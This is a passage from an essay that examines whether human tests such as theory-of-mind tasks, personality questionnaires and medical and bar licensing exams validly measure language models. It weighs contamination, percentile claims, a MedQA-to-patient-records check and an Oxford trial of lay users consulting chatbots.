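Here Xᵢ is the score on question i and ξ is the hidden trait, such as extraversion. The number λᵢ describes how strongly the question reflects the trait, αᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance, meaning that members with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. If λᵢ is large for people and near zero for models, the question measures the trait in people but something else in models. Sühr and colleagues say that researchers must test for measurement invariance before they treat a model's score as a measure of a human trait.

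Their main example is the personality questionnaire. Average human scores lie near the middle of the scale, and some questions are worded in reverse. A model that gives the same answer to every question can therefore score close to the human average.

This example is less damaging to false-belief tasks, which have right and wrong answers. Kosinski's controls were designed to catch a model that gives the same answer every time. The best reply to Sühr and colleagues builds on this use of controls. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a letter to PNAS about Kosinski's study, recommends the method used in research on animals. Animal researchers faced the same worry that a success might have a simpler explanation, such as learned association. They designed experiments to rule out the alternatives one at a time, and built a case from several kinds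 of evidence.

On this approach, a human test is a reasonable place to start, as long as nobody treats the score as the conclusion. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons with people can offer valuable insights. Their demand for measurement invariance is convincing when applied to the claim that GPT-4 has the theory of mind of a six-year-old, but less so for the claim that GPT-4 can usually work out what a misinformed character will do. The second claim is about performance, which researchers can check with more stories.

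### The mind that readers supply

Bender also offers an explanation for why people find a model's output so persuasive. In her February 2026 lecture, she extended her account of conversation to reading. Readers can't ask an absent author to clear up a misunderstanding, but they "still project a model of mind" onto the text. She cited research that links children's reading comprehension to their developing theory of mind. If she is right, the theory of mind involved in a conversation with a chatbot is the user's.

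Her example in the 2023 podcast was "Bing's A.I. Chat Reveals Its Feelings", a New York Times headline for the journalist Kevin Roose's long conversation with Microsoft's chatbot. Bender objected that the chatbot had no feelings, desires or thoughts to reveal. The newspaper later changed the headline to quote the chatbot's words "I Want to Be Alive", without presenting them as true.

Kosinski's preprint also describes a language model in mental terms. Kosinski writes that GPT-3.5 "increasingly suspects" that the label may mislead Sam as the popcorn story unfolds, but he had measured a rise in the probability of the word "chocolate". Ullman, who otherwise argues quite differently from Bender, also warned that people see minds in machines much as they see faces in clouds.

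Projection can explain why a chatbot seems to have feelings, but it can't explain the test scores. Kosinski's software scored most answers by comparing their first word with a key, so a sympathetic reader could not have counted "popcorn" as "chocolate". People also project a mind onto a friend's letter, and they are right to do so. The habit makes an impression of a mind poor evidence, but it doesn't rule out better evidence.

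In June 2026 Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie proposed other wording. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, sort the usual language into categories such as thinking, emotion, communication and agency. They object to saying that ChatGPT "struggles" with a task or that someone had to "coax" an answer from it, because both words imply feelings. They suggest these replacements, among others:

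| Usual wording | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| chatbot | conversation simulator |
| goal | success condition |
| hallucination | undesirable output |
| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

"The students used ChatGPT" is an improvement because it makes clear who did what. Other replacements lose information. An insult and an invented court case are both undesirable outputs, but only the invented case is what people call a hallucination. "Unverified" also builds a criticism into the name, and would be wrong for any agent that someone had verified. Bender and Inie admit that some of their phrases are clunky, but think that is fine if it makes people stop and think about what the technology does.

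### When mental terms help

The opposing view is that mental terms are worth using when they help to predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this argument about chess programs. The easiest way to predict a good program's next move is to assume it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen. A description of only the electronics would be accurate, but predicting the move from it would take much longer.

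Kosinski appeals to Dennett and Alan Turing, who both held that behaviour is our only evidence of whether others think. He also responds to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following instructions. Kosinski imagines a brain with each neuron replaced by a tiny room like this. No single room understands Chinese, but he thinks the whole brain would. This is a fair reply to Searle, but it doesn't answer Bender's octopus argument, which concerns what text leaves out.

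Kosinski also argued to PsyPost, in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), that human writing reflects reasoning, personality and emotion as well as grammar, so a program that predicts it must model those processes. "Must" is too strong, since davinci-003 predicted text well and still lost track of Sam. But the argument gives a reason to expect a good enough predictor to model beliefs to some extent, and the later results fit it.

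The games offer a way to test whether mental terms are useful. Sohail and colleagues fitted competing mathematical descriptions to each player's choices. In the first, the player learns only from their own payoffs and does not represent the opponent. In the second, the player tracks the opponent's habits, and in the third, the player also allows for how the opponent will react to the player's own moves. The third fitted the human players best. The researchers also found signs of reasoning about the opponent in the language models' choices, though the degree varied markedly by developer and model size. If a description that includes beliefs predicts a model's next move better than one without them, describing the model's behavior only as "text output" would lose useful information.

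The same standard can count against using mental terms. Anyone who assumed that davinci-003 knew what Sam believed would have predicted the wrong answer for the transparent bag. The same kind of assumption works much better for GPT-5 in the strategy games. Neither result supports the headline about Bing's feelings, and Kosinski told Gilson that he did not claim ChatGPT was conscious.

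## Medical and bar exams

Doctors and lawyers must pass exams before they can practise, so when a model passes one, it sounds as if the model could do the job. In December 2022, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2022) announced PubMedGPT, a model it had trained on biomedical papers. PubMedGPT correctly answered 50.3% of the questions in MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark made from questions for the US Medical Licensing Exam (USMLE). That was a record, although human candidates need about 60% to pass.

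Google researchers beat it within the month, when *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal and colleagues, 2022) reported 67.6% for a version of PaLM. In February, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT performed at or near the pass mark on all three parts of the exam. On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4 and said it had scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 scored 83% and 85% on two USMLE practice papers without any worked examples.

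### What a pass shows about a person

Bender's argument starts from the purpose of an exam, which is to check whether candidates have absorbed enough of their training. In February 2023, she and her co-host Alex Hanna used Hanna's qualification as an emergency medical technician as their example. Hanna took the training and then passed an exam written by other people, which gave the public some confidence that she was ready for a licence. The exam could leave a lot out because the training covered it.

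A language model takes the exam without that training. Its score might still correlate with the skills of a trained person, but in early 2023 nobody had shown that it did. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) cite a study of how people's USMLE scores relate to their long-term professional success, but see no compelling reason to assume that the exam serves the same purpose for models.

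Bender illustrated the gap between passing an exam and practicing medicine by imagining someone calling ChatGPT over to perform CPR. The example is weak because nobody had claimed ChatGPT could do that. Her argument is more interesting when applied to diagnosis, which a program can attempt in text. She also mocked PubMedGPT's score of 50.3%, saying she would like doctors to get more than half the questions right. But if exam scores aren't evidence of a model's competence, a score of 90% shouldn't impress her any more than 50.3% did.

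Bender also objected that PubMedGPT wasn't for anything in particular, and said of such models, "You can't evaluate them because they don't actually have a purpose." Percy Liang, who directs the Stanford centre, hoped that researchers could adapt it for simplifying medical texts, finding information and "knowledge completion". An exam score doesn't show which of these jobs a model would do well, but evaluators can test each one separately. Bender began to do this herself when she agreed that patients need simpler texts and asked whether 95% accuracy would be good enough, which an experiment could help to answer.

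The same episode shows how hard it is to judge medical output without medical training. The hosts described an invented patient with abdominal pain to Glass AI, a program that suggests diagnoses, and were puzzled when it listed anorexia as a sign of appendicitis. In medicine, anorexia means loss of appetite, a classic sign of appendicitis. But they did find a real fault when they asked for a treatment plan for the same patient. The program put an abdominal aortic aneurysm first, which was not on its own list of likely diagnoses. An exam that scores one answer per question would not reveal this kind of inconsistency.

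In *Don't Be A Lawyer, ChatGPT*, Hanna and Bender (2023) discussed GPT-3.5's bar exam results on 3 March with Kendra Albert, who teaches at Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic. The model had failed the multiple-choice part overall but reached the average pass rate in two subjects. Albert found it entirely believable that a model would soon pass, and eleven days later OpenAI announced that one had passed.

Albert's reason was that the exam is "a terrible measure of people's ability to practice law". It mostly rewards memory, and much of it covers general principles because the details differ between states. A lawyer who spends the day negotiating may never use what they memorised. A defence lawyer may have to find and interview witnesses to learn facts that aren't in the case file.

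If Albert is right, the bar exam is a poor test of human lawyers too, even though states use it to license them. Bender said that even if it were a good test of lawyers, passing it would not make GPT-3 a lawyer.

### Had the models seen the questions?

Bender also suspected that models had seen some of the test material in training. In the February episode she read out an article from the medical news site STAT, whose authors had given ChatGPT 45 short case descriptions. Its top three suggestions included the right diagnosis 87% of the time, compared with 84% for doctors. The authors had used the same cases in earlier research, so Bender pointed out that the cases could have been in ChatGPT's training data. In April Bender and Hanna noted that GPT-4's system card, a document about the model's risks, did not describe the model's training data.

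The clearest evidence of memorisation came from programming puzzles. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the coding-contest site Codeforces, and none of ten recent easy ones. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, then tried problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the right contest, with the round number off by one.

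OpenAI had tried to find test questions in the training data. It removed spaces and symbols, picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and searched for exact matches. Kapoor and Narayanan called this method superficial because it would miss a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers.

The exam results are harder to explain this way. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that Nori's team included questions from behind a paywall, which GPT-4 was less likely to have seen. They also inferred that the bar exam was new, because OpenAI had worked with outside legal specialists to run it. Memorisation also means something different in medicine. A coding puzzle is meant to test whether the candidate can work out a solution, but a question about the usual drug for a disease asks for a fact that doctors also have to memorise.

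Kapoor and Narayanan's deeper objection is that exam questions resemble one another much more than they resemble a professional's daily work. A model trained on thousands of old questions can therefore answer a new one with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. They cited Bender for the conclusion that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when bots take them.

### The 90th percentile

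OpenAI's bar exam figure also has a problem with its scoring. GPT-4 scored 298, and the most common pass mark is 270, so it passed comfortably. But the organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The 90th percentile matches an unofficial conversion based on a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. GPT-4's rank falls when the comparison group changes:

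| Comparison group | Percentile overall | Percentile on the written part |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 69th |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | about 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. The right-hand column is also less certain because of doubts about how the graders marked GPT-4's essays.

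These corrections don't help Bender's argument, because if the exam doesn't measure competence in models, neither the 48th percentile nor the 90th shows how competent GPT-4 is. They do matter to anyone who took the headline as a comparison with working lawyers. Among people who had passed, GPT-4 was roughly average overall and did badly on the written part, which is closer to a lawyer's work than multiple choice is.

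### Checking an exam against real patients

An exam could be a useful test for models if their scores predicted how well they did real work. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) explain why a test's value depends on the claim it is used to support. Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook problems in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. They also warn against discarding a test altogether because it fails to support the most ambitious claim.

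Alaa and colleagues tried such a check on MedQA. Their team included Deborah Raji, who had led the 2021 benchmark paper with Bender. They took questions whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, and matched each to ten patient records from a large academic medical centre in which the doctor's plan mentioned the same drug or diagnosis. They then calculated

α = P(correct on real-world case | correct on MedQA)

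α is the chance that a model gets a patient's case right, given that it got the matching exam question right. For a perfect exam, α would be close to 1.

| Model | MedQA | Patient records | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
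| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

A hospital could not have used the exam scores to pick the best model for its records. Llama 3 came sixth of seven on the exam but first on the records, and the correlation between the models' two scores is close to zero. Models did do better on patients who matched an exam question they had answered correctly, by 1 to 14 percentage points depending on the model. Alaa and colleagues call this little improvement, which is fair for GPT-4 but slightly understates the gain for Orpomed.

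GPT-4 often gave no answer for the real notes, so its 28% doesn't necessarily show a lack of medical knowledge. MedQA also offers a list of possible answers, which a patient's record does not, and the models did worse on the exam when the researchers lengthened the list. Alaa and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, since it covered only seven models and one medical centre. It shows that researchers can test for the link Bender says is missing, and that the link looked weak for these models.

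### The Oxford trial

Doctors writing hospital notes know what other doctors need, but patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when laypeople describe symptoms to a language model. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them scenarios such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right choice for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

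The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a web search. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
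|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models alone. Those using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The chatbots made no significant difference to whether participants chose the right course of action, which they did 43% of the time overall.

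Bean's team read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when a chatbot suggested the right condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

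The team then scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. These scores were largely uncorrelated with how participants did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while the people using it scored below 20%. Tests in which another language model played the patient didn't predict the participants' results well either.

The trial supports Bender's claim that passing an exam doesn't demonstrate some of the skills people get from training, such as asking about what patients leave out. A doctor who could diagnose only patients who described their symptoms perfectly would not be competent. The trial is harder to reconcile with her description of ChatGPT's medical answers as "made up sequences of words", because the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they were given all the details.

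The trial ran between August and October 2024, so the models it tested are old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's supervisors, told the University of Oxford (2026) that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials.

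### Models in clinics and legal work

Some studies of professional tasks are much more favourable to language models. Bean and colleagues cite one by Peter Brodeur and others in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one. The model alone did better than both groups. In 2025 Brodeur's team added real patients from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 gave second opinions at three stages, from triage to admission, and outperformed experienced doctors who had the same information. Emergency records are untidy, so this result is a better guide to diagnostic skill than any licensing exam.

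In another 2025 study, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a program that checked clinicians' decisions during routine visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. The study found no clear difference in how patients fared afterwards. Unlike the Oxford participants, the clinicians knew which details to record and could recognise a bad suggestion.

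In an experiment reported in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete six realistic legal tasks with or without AI. The AI tools made the students faster at most of the tasks and improved the quality of their work. One of the tools, OpenAI's o1-preview, also introduced some invented material, which is a serious fault in a legal document and one that a multiple-choice exam cannot reveal.

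These studies test the models on professional work directly, as Kapoor and Narayanan had recommended in 2023. None of the researchers checked whether exam scores predicted the results, so the studies do not validate the exams. But the results are evidence against treating Bender's criticism of the exams as proof that the models had no professional skill. The evidence is strongest for diagnosis from written records and for helping trained people. It is much weaker for replacing them, and no study in the clinic or the law school required a model to take responsibility for a patient or client.

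### Does breadth count as evidence?

Another defence of the exams is that, although a single pass may prove little, the same models also write code, hold conversations and solve research problems. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued in Nature that this breadth is itself evidence of general intelligence, which they gave a common definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they pointed out that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that while no single test is decisive, "evidence accumulates".

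Chen's team sorted the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson summarised for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. The team judged that the leading models had already reached the lower two levels.

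Passing many tests is stronger evidence of competence if the tests have different weaknesses. A model might have memorised one exam or found a trick that works on another, but separate flukes become less likely to explain its success as the number of tests grows. If all the tests share a weakness, adding more helps much less. Professional exams do share weaknesses, since they are written tests with many published examples. The mathematical results of 2026 are more useful to Chen's case because no model could have memorised answers that did not yet exist.

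In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argued that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour without invoking understanding. To establish general intelligence, he would want evidence of behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully explain. This standard is too strict, because a complete account of how neurons fire might explain everything a doctor does, and nobody would conclude from it that the doctor understands nothing.

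The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better objection in the comments at Daily Nous. He wrote that an enormous table of ready-made replies could, in principle, pass any typed test without being intelligent. When we infer intelligence from a person's answers, we rely on knowing that a human brain produced them. He compared this with judging fruit in a grocery store. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people are making convincing imitations.

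This generalizes Bender's exam argument. What we already know about the candidate affects what a good answer shows. But Maudlin also said that output alone could never persuade him. That standard is too strict for patients and clients, who need to know whether the advice will be right next time. A long record on new cases can give them a good deal of evidence about whether it will.

Chen and colleagues also considered the objection that language models do not set their own goals or act unprompted. They answered that intelligence does not require this, and compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave accurate answers only when consulted. That may be a fair reply about intelligence, but an oracle is a poor description of a doctor. The people in the Oxford trial had something close to an oracle and did not know what to ask it.
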